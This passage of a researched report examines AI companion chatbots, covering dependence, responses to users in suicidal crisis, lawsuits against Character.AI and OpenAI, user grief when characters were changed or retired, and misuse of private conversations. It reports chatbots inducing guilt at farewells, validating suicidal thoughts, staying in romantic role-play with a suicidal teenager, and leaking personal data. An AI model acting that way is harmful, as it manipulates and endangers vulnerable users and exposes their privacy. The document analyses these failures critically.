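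The direction of causation is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues took into account how people had been doing a year earlier, but they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as current chatbot use and wellbeing. Someone who became depressed in the meantime might have withdrawn from friends and talked to a chatbot instead. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were also less likely to complete the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could not know how the 743 people who dropped out would have answered.

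### What held people then, and what is new

De Freitas explains the bond with companions through attachment theory, which psychologists developed to describe how infants relate to their carers. People who are attached to someone stay close to them, suffer when separated, turn to them for comfort and draw confidence from them to explore the world. De Freitas finds all four signs among companion users, though he admits that the evidence for the last is the weakest. In one survey he describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.

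Most of the features that produce such attachments predate language models. XiaoIce was available at any hour, and The Independent reported that it was busiest between 11.30 p.m. and 1 a.m., when friends are asleep. The chatbot asked one woman whether she had recovered from a cold and helped her count sheep. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, student users of Replika likewise said that it was always there and did not judge them.

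Both bots also remembered details about their users. XiaoIce kept a profile of each user and had a nickname for the man in the 71 sessions. The reviewers whom Ta and colleagues studied liked that Replika remembered what they had said. Language models have made memory far more flexible, because a companion can now refer to last month's argument with a sister in new words and connect it with today's. No trial has yet compared the same companion with and without long-term memory, so the idea that memory contributes to dependence is a plausible guess. Removing memory would also have a drawback, as Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, because the companion could miss the significance of something alarming that a child had said the night before.

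XiaoIce could already hold spoken conversations in 2017. Today's voices sound much more natural, but the revised results of the MIT and OpenAI trial give no good evidence that voice by itself makes people more dependent within a month.

Fluency has probably changed more. Replika's early reviewers complained of nonsensical and repeated messages, which reminded users that they were talking to a machine. A language model rarely makes these mistakes, and it can respond specifically to what someone is upset about, which should make more people feel heard. Because of this fluency, people have also become attached to products that weren't sold as companions. The participants in *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant and Replika as a writing assistant. Like the Replika users on Reddit years before, they formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot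 was really a person.

Users describe dependence in much the same way as they did then. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of what users write to current companions, one participant was sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". Orbiter had said something very similar about having only XiaoIce to talk to. Another participant in the study told the companion that it no longer seemed as invested in their relationship. Users may also choose companions over people more often now. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, which De Freitas cites, a third had at some point chosen an AI over a person for an important or serious conversation. This shows that chatbots are no longer only a last resort for people with nobody else, though making that choice once is not dependence.

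Simulated need is the hardest of the old features to justify. Availability and memory help the user, but a chatbot that claims to be lonely gives the user a duty towards something that may have no needs. De Freitas thinks such claims engage people's instinct to care for others, which would make leaving harder, because the user would feel they were abandoning someone as well as losing a source of comfort. He predicts that guilt-inducing farewells work better on users who are already attached. If so, the experiments on farewells underestimate the effect on long-term users, because they used people who had only just met the chatbot. He also predicts that people who feel responsible for a companion will withdraw more from other people. Neither prediction has been tested directly yet.

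A company could test both without making anyone's companion more manipulative. It could take a companion that already tells users it misses them and remove those lines for a randomly chosen half of its long-term users. Six months later, it would need to ask both groups how often they see friends, whether they have tried to cut down on using the companion, and whether they feel guilty when they do. The companion could keep its other features, such as being available at midnight and remembering the user's exam.

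## How did companions respond to users in crisis?

The social chatbots of the 2010s could often detect that a user was unhappy, but not whether the user was in danger. Language models usually recognise an open statement about suicide, but their responses are less reliable. Lawsuits over several deaths allege that chatbots continued conversations they should have redirected.

A chatbot can fail a suicidal user by misunderstanding a message, or by understanding it and still giving a reply that leaves the user no safer. The old systems mostly failed by misunderstanding, which more capable models do less often. Whether a chatbot acts on what it understands depends on how its maker trained it and on what else happens when the system detects a risk.

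### Comfort from a database

Zhou and colleagues write that "Comforting Me for 33 Days", XiaoIce's skill for users in a very bad mood, ran on the same engine as general chat but with a specialised database. XiaoIce therefore searched for a reply to a desperate person much as it did for a reply about a pop singer, but in a different collection of sentences.

The skill started in 50 million sessions, but that figure measures how often the software detected such a mood, not how many people were at risk or whether any of them got help. Zhou and colleagues list the skill under "Deep Engagement", alongside counting sheep and tongue twisters, and say that such skills improve long-term engagement. By that standard, a desperate user who kept coming back counted as a success, regardless of their condition.

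Mood is also a poor measure of danger. Someone who has just failed a third driving test may write that they hate everything, while someone who has been in despair for weeks may calmly mention that they have found a new home for their dog. The second message is less negative but should worry a friend more. To recognize the risk, a system has to connect that message with what the person wrote last week, and XiaoIce's working memory started empty in every session.

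Finding out whether someone is safe takes several questions, each of which depends on the last answer. XiaoIce picked each reply separately from stored sentences, most of them from other people's conversations, so even a kind reply was unlikely to lead to the right next question.

### "Time to go to bed"

Zhou and colleagues print a long conversation in which a woman trades playful insults with XiaoIce until the mood changes. She writes that reality is often hard to accept, then mentions a love she can't reach. XiaoIce replies with something like a dictionary entry, that the unreachable is too far to reach. The woman answers that if even XiaoIce thinks so, "what's the meaning of a human's life?"

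The published translation softens her question, which in the Chinese original is closer to "then what's the point of living?" XiaoIce replied that it was not a matter of liking or not liking, and that it just felt unreal. The Chinese word for "point" can also refer to romantic interest, which may be why the search returned a reply about liking. The woman wrote that fantasy no longer existed. XiaoIce told her it was time to go to bed and wished her good night.

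The user may not have been in danger. People ask what the point of living is after a bad day at work, and she was soon joking again, with laughing emojis. But XiaoIce could not have detected whether she was in danger when it told her to go to bed, and a friend would have asked what she meant.

The developers present the conversation as a success in which XiaoIce won the user's "trust and friendship" through humour and empathy. They describe some of her questions as challenging, such as "you are all lies" and "who is your daddy", but don't mention the question about living. The safeguards they describe elsewhere in the paper, forced breaks and late-night suggestions to go to bed, would not have helped her.

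### What outsiders found at the time

Phone assistants had similar gaps. In 2016 Adam Miner and colleagues tested how Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice and Microsoft's Cortana responded to statements about suicidal thoughts, depression, rape and abuse. Only Siri and Google Now answered "I want to commit suicide" with a helpline, and only Cortana did so for "I was raped". None of the four recognised "I am being abused" as a cause for concern. Developers had evidently prepared for some statements and not others, much as Tay had prepared replies about Eric Garner but none about rape.

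Some users nevertheless believed that a chatbot had saved them. Eugenia Kuyda described messages from such users when Replika launched in 2017. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the app, published by Maples and colleagues in 2024, 30 (3%) said that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

These reports should be taken seriously, because talking to a chatbot may help someone get through a night when they have nobody else to talk to. But the survey can't establish how many lives Replika saved. It had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass without a chatbot. It also included only current Replika users, so it would have missed anyone who had left after a harmful reply. The students answered in late 2021, when Replika combined scripts with an early language model, and the survey did not test which of these had helped.

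### The Character.AI cases

The best-known lawsuit against a companion product concerns Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in 2024, alleging that his long and intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots had led to his death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

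The messages that became public show both kinds of failure. When Setzer told a character openly that he was thinking about suicide, it objected, but in the role of a girlfriend who could not bear to lose him. In their last exchange, he wrote about coming home to the character. Anyone who remembered the earlier messages would have had reason to worry about what he meant, but the character continued the romantic role-play and urged him to come.

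The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, sued in 2025. They say she repeatedly told a Character.AI character about her suicidal thoughts, and that it comforted her but never directed her to help.

*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled several of these suits in early 2026. As a result, no trial tested whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. In October the company filed for bankruptcy, which *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that intends to keep the platform running. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

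### The OpenAI cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls it the first wrongful-death suit against the company. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

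The parents also claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of their son's safety (Fortune, 2025). According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of using the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

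OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. Both sides could be right about the facts, because a chatbot can repeatedly give someone a helpline number and still write things in between that make matters worse. Adam kept describing the same thoughts after the first few referrals, which was a sign that giving him a helpline number was not enough.

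More families then sued OpenAI. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases, including the Raines', to be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A separate case over two deaths is in federal court, where a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The San Francisco court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is legally responsible.

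One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that a person with his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia", the ancient Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter for words about death would not flag either of them. Recognising the danger requires noticing what a boy is concluding about himself from a discussion of philosophy.

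A complaint quotes messages that the plaintiff chose from what may be thousands, and a suicide rarely has a single cause. The quoted messages are strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but much weaker evidence that it caused a death. Lawsuits also can't show how often chatbots fail, because people don't sue over conversations that went well.

### How many users are at risk?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. The estimate relied on OpenAI's own definitions and detection software, and the company warned that such conversations are hard to count because they are so rare.

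With this many suicidal users, even a small rate of bad replies affects a large number of people. ChatGPT didn't necessarily make these users suicidal. About 5% of American adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people.

Rarity also makes it difficult to decide what a detector should trigger. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the users who show explicit signs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

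| Out of 1 million users | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Showing explicit signs | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Everyone else | 998,500 | 9,985 |

Only about one flag in eight would be correct. The mistakes do little harm if a flag makes the chatbot ask "Are you thinking about suicide?", but if it sends the police to someone's door, about seven of every eight visits would go to the wrong person. A company therefore needs a series of responses that starts with a question and becomes drastic only when the answers confirm the risk.

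### How well do models respond?

In a study published in August 2025, RAND Corporation researchers led by Ryan McBain asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. None of the chatbots directly answered any of the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. For the questions in between, which are harder to write rules for, the level of risk made little difference to whether the chatbots answered.

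Companion products did much worse than general assistants in a test that Brewster and colleagues published in October 2025. They wrote to 25 chatbots in the voice of a teenager facing a health emergency, such as suicidal thoughts. The general assistants responded appropriately about 83% of the time and the companions about 22%. Personas may explain part of the gap. An assistant can give advice directly, but a companion playing a boyfriend or a vampire has to break character first, and its maker may have trained or instructed it to stay in role.

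OpenAI reported in the same month that an updated GPT-5 gave the replies OpenAI wanted in 91% of a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for this test, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to everyday use. The mental health experts who rated replies for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a reasonable clinician would probably have accepted some of the replies counted as failures.

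Language models can still fail to recognize that a user may be in crisis, especially when the user never mentions suicide. Moore and colleagues (2025) wrote messages in which a person described a loss and then asked a factual question that was dangerous to answer in that context. Some chatbots expressed sympathy for the loss and then answered the question, without recognizing how the two might be connected.

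### When the conversation gets long

On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published "Helping people when they need it most", a post that Bloomberg Government describes as a list of safeguards the company hoped to improve. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its own rules after many more messages.

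Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry laboratory found the same pattern in November 2025, when they tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as teenagers might use them. The chatbots handled single, explicit messages fairly well but did worse in longer conversations, where they missed warning signs spread over several messages. OpenAI had said a month earlier that its updated GPT-5 remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The two results may not conflict, because a test based on explicit statements is easier than one based on hints.

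The content of a conversation is probably a cause too, along with its length. Lu and colleagues found that emotional disclosures pushed models away from their usual assistant character, and a person in crisis is likely to write such messages. The model's earlier replies add to the effect. If it has spent an hour agreeing that nobody understands the user, advice to call a parent no longer fits the conversation it is continuing.

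Software that judges each message separately has the opposite weakness. The rest of the conversation doesn't affect its judgment, but it also can't detect where the conversation is heading. A hundred moderately worrying messages in a month mean something different from one, so a company needs to add them up across sessions and have a person review the total. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert parents, after a human review, when its systems detect that a teenager may be in acute distress.

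### Should the chatbot end the conversation?

The Raine complaint faults OpenAI for not ending Adam's conversations, and there is a good argument for ending them. Once a chatbot has started to encourage someone's suicidal thoughts, every further reply does harm. Its maker can end the conversation immediately, whereas fixing the model takes weeks.

XiaoIce ended, or tried to end, a worrying conversation by saying good night, which is not a safeguard. A user in crisis may feel a sudden ending as one more rejection, and they can open another chatbot within seconds. If they have confided only in a chatbot, ending the conversation also removes the one place where they have been honest.

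It is usually better for the chatbot to continue the conversation than to end it. It should drop the role-play, ask directly about suicide, refuse anything that could help the user come to harm, and keep working towards one practical step, such as telling a particular person tonight. If it can't do this reliably, the maker should stop the conversation and connect the user to a person. A developer can test this by having a simulated user role-play with a companion for a hundred turns and mention only near the end that they have found a new home for their dog, which can be a warning sign of suicide.

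## What happened when a character was changed or shut down?

When a company changes or shuts down a chatbot, the users most attached to it often react as if they had lost someone. This happened with Replika in February 2023, Soulmate later that year and ChatGPT in August 2025. Companies sometimes have to change a character because it does harm, but they have seldom given users proper warning or let them keep anything.

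### How the first bots ended

Microsoft withdrew Zo in stages during 2019. Zo stopped posting on Instagram, Twitter and Facebook on 1 March and stopped chatting on Twitter, Skype and Kik on 7 March. It left Facebook Messenger and Samsung phones on the AT&T network on 19 July, and GroupMe on 7 September. Microsoft listed the dates on Zo's website and seems to have posted the GroupMe date by August, so GroupMe users had a few weeks' warning if they looked there. There is no sign that Microsoft let users save their conversations, and nobody seems to have studied how they felt about losing Zo.

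In 2020, a separate company chaired by Harry Shum took over XiaoIce and Rinna and kept both characters' names. The company in Japan named after Rinna, a schoolgirl chatbot, later published Japanese language models that anyone could download. By 2026, XiaoIce's company in China had closed its main app, X Eva, and most of the founding team had left.

Users may object to changes in a character even when the service keeps running. According to press reports, some XiaoIce users protested when the developers made its replies tamer.

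### Replika before and after February 2023

Replika grew out of a memorial bot for Roman Mazurenko. Luka built the bot in 2016 by training a neural network on more than 8,000 lines of his text messages, which his friends and family had provided. Some of them found the bot comforting and others disturbing. Replika at first chose some replies from prepared sentences and generated others with a sequence-to-sequence model. It began using GPT-3 in 2020 and later ran on language models that Luka had trained further.

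A language model could generate a love scene that nobody had scripted, and Luka charged Replika users for this. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) gives the subscription price as $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could make their Replika a partner or spouse, and about half of all users had a romantic relationship with theirs.

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's developer, Luka, had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for everyone, including adults outside Italy. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". Luka had not announced the change, and users did not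 know why it had happened or whether it was permanent. Moderators of a Replika community on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used neural networks to classify their mood:

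| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts that mention a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |
| Posts that mention mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |

Negative posts grew sixfold while total posts grew fourfold, so the negative share rose from about 25% to 38%. It stayed high for most of the month. The share did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the reaction. The researchers also read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. In 60, the writer was sad about changes to their Replika, and 40 described losing it altogether.

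The evidence on mental health is weaker. Posts with phrases such as "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63, but that was still fewer than one in 150 posts, and such a phrase is not a diagnosis. People who didn't mind the change also had little reason to post.

De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things, to find out whether they would feel grief or just annoyance. On a 100-point scale of mourning, Replika averaged 64, a pet 75, a favourite game character 55 and a favourite brand 47. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika, so the mourning scores reflect more than the inconvenience of losing a useful product. However, Replika's chief executive helped recruit these users through the company's official channels, so they were probably more loyal than most.

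Inspired by Luka's partial reversal, the researchers also asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested in them. Mourning averaged 51 out of 100, or 39 if the company also let users return to the old version, so the option reduced the sense of loss but didn't remove it. When the imagined update changed nothing, the same offer raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

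### Soulmate

Soulmate, another companion app, closed in September 2023. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company gave about a week's notice and no help with the transition. The communication researcher Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the closure. Many described the closure as a literal or metaphorical death.

How users coped depended on what they thought their companion was. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, summarises Banks's finding that people who saw the character as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who saw it as part of the app grieved for it as dead. Banks's sample of 58 volunteers could show the range of reactions but not how common each was. The finding is still useful because a company can make a character more portable by letting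 users save its description and their conversations.

### GPT-4o's two withdrawals

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Some users were already mourning it. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

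The restored model did not always answer the users who chose it. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could mean several hundred thousand people.

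Lai analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days around GPT-4o's first withdrawal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. Many users also resented having no say, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reflect the views of committed protesters rather than most users. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag up to March 2026 and found that the protest had broadened to include how OpenAI made such decisions and whether the newer models were adequate replacements.

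Users called those newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of OpenAI's models, concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. If that is right, users may have been missing something else about GPT-4o, such as its familiar manner or its readiness to agree with them.

Users reacted more mildly to GPT-5 than Replika's users did to their update. In a comparison of Reddit posts described by De Freitas, Replika's users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion's personality was completely gone. On both services, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to write about poor mental health and to want the old version back. ChatGPT probably had fewer such users, since most people used it for other things.

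Research on these losses is still at an early stage. For *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026), Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues screened 977 records and found only 14 studies that met their criteria. They tentatively concluded that losing an AI companion can resemble a break-up.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October under Chapter 11, an American procedure for reorganising or selling a business under court supervision. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports that Disney had agreed to buy some of the company's assets. The purchase includes a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, but not the chat platform.

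Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.ai, including its brand, apps and AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash and that the platform had 21 million user accounts. Little is publicly known about the buyer, which Dent (2026) calls a mystery company in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*.

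If the court approves the sale, adults will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and Character.AI expects to complete the transfer around 31 December. The accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. These users had already lost open-ended chat in 2025, and they now seem likely to lose their saved characters and conversations too. For adults, the sale preserves the records but doesn't guarantee that the characters will stay the same. The new owner could change the model, the filters or the price in January. (The next section covers what happens to users' private information.)

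### One update, every character

XiaoIce's developers could filter its database or rewrite a few prepared lines without changing its other replies. A companion built on a language model has its own description and memories, but it may share the model with the platform's other characters. When the company replaces that model, all of these characters can change at once, even if nobody has edited their descriptions.

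Training a model to flatter users less may improve a tutor character, but it could also make a shy poet blunt and an affectionate grandmother distant. A company can test popular characters before such an update, but not every character that users have written. When Character.AI introduced its PipSqueak 2 model, users complained that characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities.

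The change can even come from a company the user has never dealt with, because some companion services rent their model from another developer. Do and colleagues mention Janitor AI, a role-play service that lost access to a model because of its supplier's terms.

Language models also make a character easier to save, because a user can copy its description and old conversations into another service. The result may still disappoint, because a new model given the same name and shared history may have a different sense of humour. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, quotes a user who was grieving because their companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5", though the user knew that other people had transferred theirs successfully.

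### When a character does harm

Do and colleagues catalogued 30 changes and closures from February 2023 to May 2026, half of which were made for safety or regulatory reasons. Some were plainly justified. If a companion encourages self-harm, its maker has to stop it, even if users like the character as it is. Attached users may be the least able to judge the danger, and letting them return to the old version would keep the people most influenced by the harmful character in contact with it. Several families allege in lawsuits that GPT-4o validated suicidal thoughts, which is a serious argument against keeping a model just because its users love it.

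An abrupt change can hurt people, some of whom have nobody else to talk to, so the duty to correct a character justifies only as much change as the harm requires. The Italian authority objected to what minors could see, yet Luka took erotic role-play away from paying adults around the world. A temporary block may have been fair if Luka couldn't quickly tell adults from children, but that wouldn't explain why users had to discover it when their chatbot partner rejected their advances.

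In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) proposes a compromise in which users choose which features an update should preserve if possible, such as a familiar voice, shared memories or a way of joking. The proposal is for future robots and has not been tested, but it would suit chatbots too. For example, a company could stop a companion from discouraging its user's friendships without deleting its memory of the user's sister.

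The compromise fails when the harmful trait is the one the user values most. Someone may love a companion because it agrees with everything, including a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine. The company can't make that companion safe without changing what the user loves about it. The company should correct the behaviour immediately and explain what it changed, so that the user doesn't mistake the new disagreement for personal rejection.

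### Ending a character well

Companies that close a product to save money have no comparable excuse. Of the 30 events Do and colleagues list, only 10 came with adequate notice and only 8 with practical help, such as a way to save conversations or keep using an old version. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations. Embodied, which made the Moxie robot for children aged five to ten, released software meant to preserve the robot's basic functions after its online service closed.

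Do and colleagues also examined 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from communities affected by 19 of the events, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after, and used software to classify their language. After an average event, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by 11.5%, although the range of plausible values includes no change. If the software had flagged 2% of posts before an event, it would have flagged about 2.2% afterwards. The odds of lonely language rose by 49% more when the company had offered no practical help.

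These figures support offering help, but they don't prove that it works. Companies that help may also make gentler changes, and the researchers included most events only if users had publicly complained. The software might also mistake a post about a chatbot's "death" for one about the writer's own death. Lack of notice had no detectable immediate effect on depressive language, but it was followed by a faster rise over the next few days. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, provides more direct evidence for giving notice. People warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than those whose interaction stopped suddenly, and the benefit was greatest for people who were more attached.

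In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) write that no platform has deliberately designed how a companion ends. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, lists recommendations from research on such endings, including advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode", readable chat exports and a deliberate farewell.

When a character is shut down, its farewell needs the most care. A character that begs the user not to let it die would repeat the clingy goodbyes of today's companion apps, in a situation the user can't change. The company should announce the closure in its own name. The character should help the user save whatever they want to keep, and say goodbye without promising to return.

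A company that has run out of money may have no staff left to build an export tool. Embodied closed after a funding round fell through, and Soulmate's users got only a week's notice. Makers of companions should therefore build the tool, and decide how much notice they will give, while the business is still financially sound.

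## What became of the private things people told them?

Microsoft stored XiaoIce's conversations and reused them, so the chatbot could answer one person with text from a stranger's conversation. In South Korea, a chatbot that also reused stored messages gave out names and addresses. Language models seldom repeat a private message word for word, but their makers still collect intimate conversations, and companions with long-term memory keep more of them in one place.

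### Conversations as raw material

After the launch in May 2014, Microsoft began adding users' conversations with XiaoIce to the database of paired messages and replies that XiaoIce searched for answers. By May 2018, these conversations amounted to more than 30 billion pairs, according to Zhou and colleagues, and were the source of 70% of XiaoIce's replies.

Each conversation could provide material for later ones. Even practical requests helped. Zhou and colleagues list "large amounts of training data" among the benefits of adding new skills.

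Suppose a woman tells XiaoIce that her husband has left, and it sends a comforting reply. Months later, a man writes something similar, and the search matches his message with hers and returns the same reply. He never sees her message, but it helped select his answer. If Microsoft also stored what users wrote back to the bot as possible replies, he could receive a sentence she wrote. The paper's description of the database doesn't specify which half of an exchange XiaoIce could reuse, though the difference matters greatly for privacy.

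Microsoft filtered out pairs that contained personally identifiable information, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how many the filter missed. If one in a thousand of the 30 billion pairs contained a name or address and the filter caught 99.9% of those, 30,000 would remain. A sentence can also identify someone without a name or number. Any neighbour could identify the woman in "My sister teaches at the only school on the island and is leaving the priest."

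### The quarrel over WeChat groups

The first public argument about XiaoIce and privacy began within days of its launch. Microsoft had released 100,000 copies of the bot on WeChat, each with its own account, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat, Microsoft trade fire over 'killing' of chatbot* (2014). Users could add them to group chats. On 1 June 2014, WeChat's owner, Tencent, deleted almost all the copies.

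Global Times' *Microsoft,Tencent in chatbot spat* (2014) reports that Tencent said many users had asked whether their chats might leak. Tencent also accused the bots of simulating users' actions and registering junk accounts in bulk. According to Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo* (2014), Tencent claimed that XiaoIce automatically collected birthdays, phone numbers and addresses. Microsoft denied the accusations, blamed paid commenters for the privacy complaints, and said its protections were stricter than WeChat's.

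The claim that XiaoIce harvested personal details remains unproven, and Tencent had a commercial reason to remove a popular newcomer. But the concern about groups was reasonable, because one member could invite the bot into a conversation among people who had never agreed to talk in front of it. By 2018, XiaoIce had a classifier that decided whether a user was talking to the bot or to other people, but it could do so only after receiving what the user had said.

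XiaoIce moved to Weibo later in June and announced that it would join a conversation only when someone mentioned it. This rule did not limit what data Microsoft could keep.

### What Microsoft told users

During the dispute, Microsoft said that XiaoIce's replies had nothing to do with records of people's chats. It also told China Daily that customer information "temporarily stored on company servers is safe" (Gao, 2014, *Microsoft cries 'murder' after suspension of Xiaobing robot*). That September, Di Li, who managed the bot, said it wiped dialogues and private information immediately, "without any recording" (Wang, 2014, *Microsoft tries again with chat robot Xiaobing*).

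A year later, another Microsoft manager, Yao Baogang, said, "We don't keep any of the data." The New York Times' *For Sympathetic Ear, More Chinese Turn to Smartphone Program* (2015) adds that the company admitted keeping some general information, such as a user's mood, for a limited time so that XiaoIce could ask about it later.

Li later co-authored the paper that reports the 30 billion pairs. It says only that the collection began after the launch, so his statement may have been true when he made it. Microsoft may also have deleted the link between a conversation and a person while keeping the text. Either way, someone who relied on these assurances would not have expected the chatbot to use their conversations to answer strangers.

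Zhou and colleagues write that users "should always remain in control over who gets access to what information". Their example is a man who missed a promotion and would tell his friends, but probably not his co-workers and certainly not telemarketers. They apply this principle to what XiaoIce might reveal when it brings users together in groups, but not to Microsoft's use of the conversations. When they describe the database and discuss privacy, they don't say whether users had agreed to the reuse, could refuse it or could have an exchange removed. They also print long conversations that they call "highly personal and sensitive", including one about a break-up, without saying whether the users had consented to publication.

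By the time XiaoIce became a separate company, its use of people's conversations was public knowledge. Caixin Global's *Microsoft Spins Off Sassy Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) described every love letter and confession as fuel for its algorithm. Li told Sixth Tone that the company followed Europe's strict data protection rules and stored users' personal information separately from their conversations. Separate storage makes a leak less dangerous, but it doesn't give users a say in how the company uses what they wrote. One user complained that "we were used as tools to make her smart". But Liu Taolei, who had called XiaoIce his first love, said that for lonely people like him, "these problems mean nothing."

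### Lee Luda

The clearest demonstration of the risk came from South Korea, just after the period of the early social chatbots. In December 2020, the start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. It attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month.

Scatter Lab also ran Science of Love, an app in which people submitted their chats from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, and paid for an analysis of how much affection they showed. The company used these chats, and others from a similar app called Text At, to build Luda. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* summarises what the country's data protection regulator found:

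- Scatter Lab trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses.
- It put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, and Luda replied by selecting one of them.
- It published AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub together with 1,431 messages, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations as well as people's relationships.

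Luda's convincing manner thus came from real young women, many of them writing to their partners. According to *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021), Luda also gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers.

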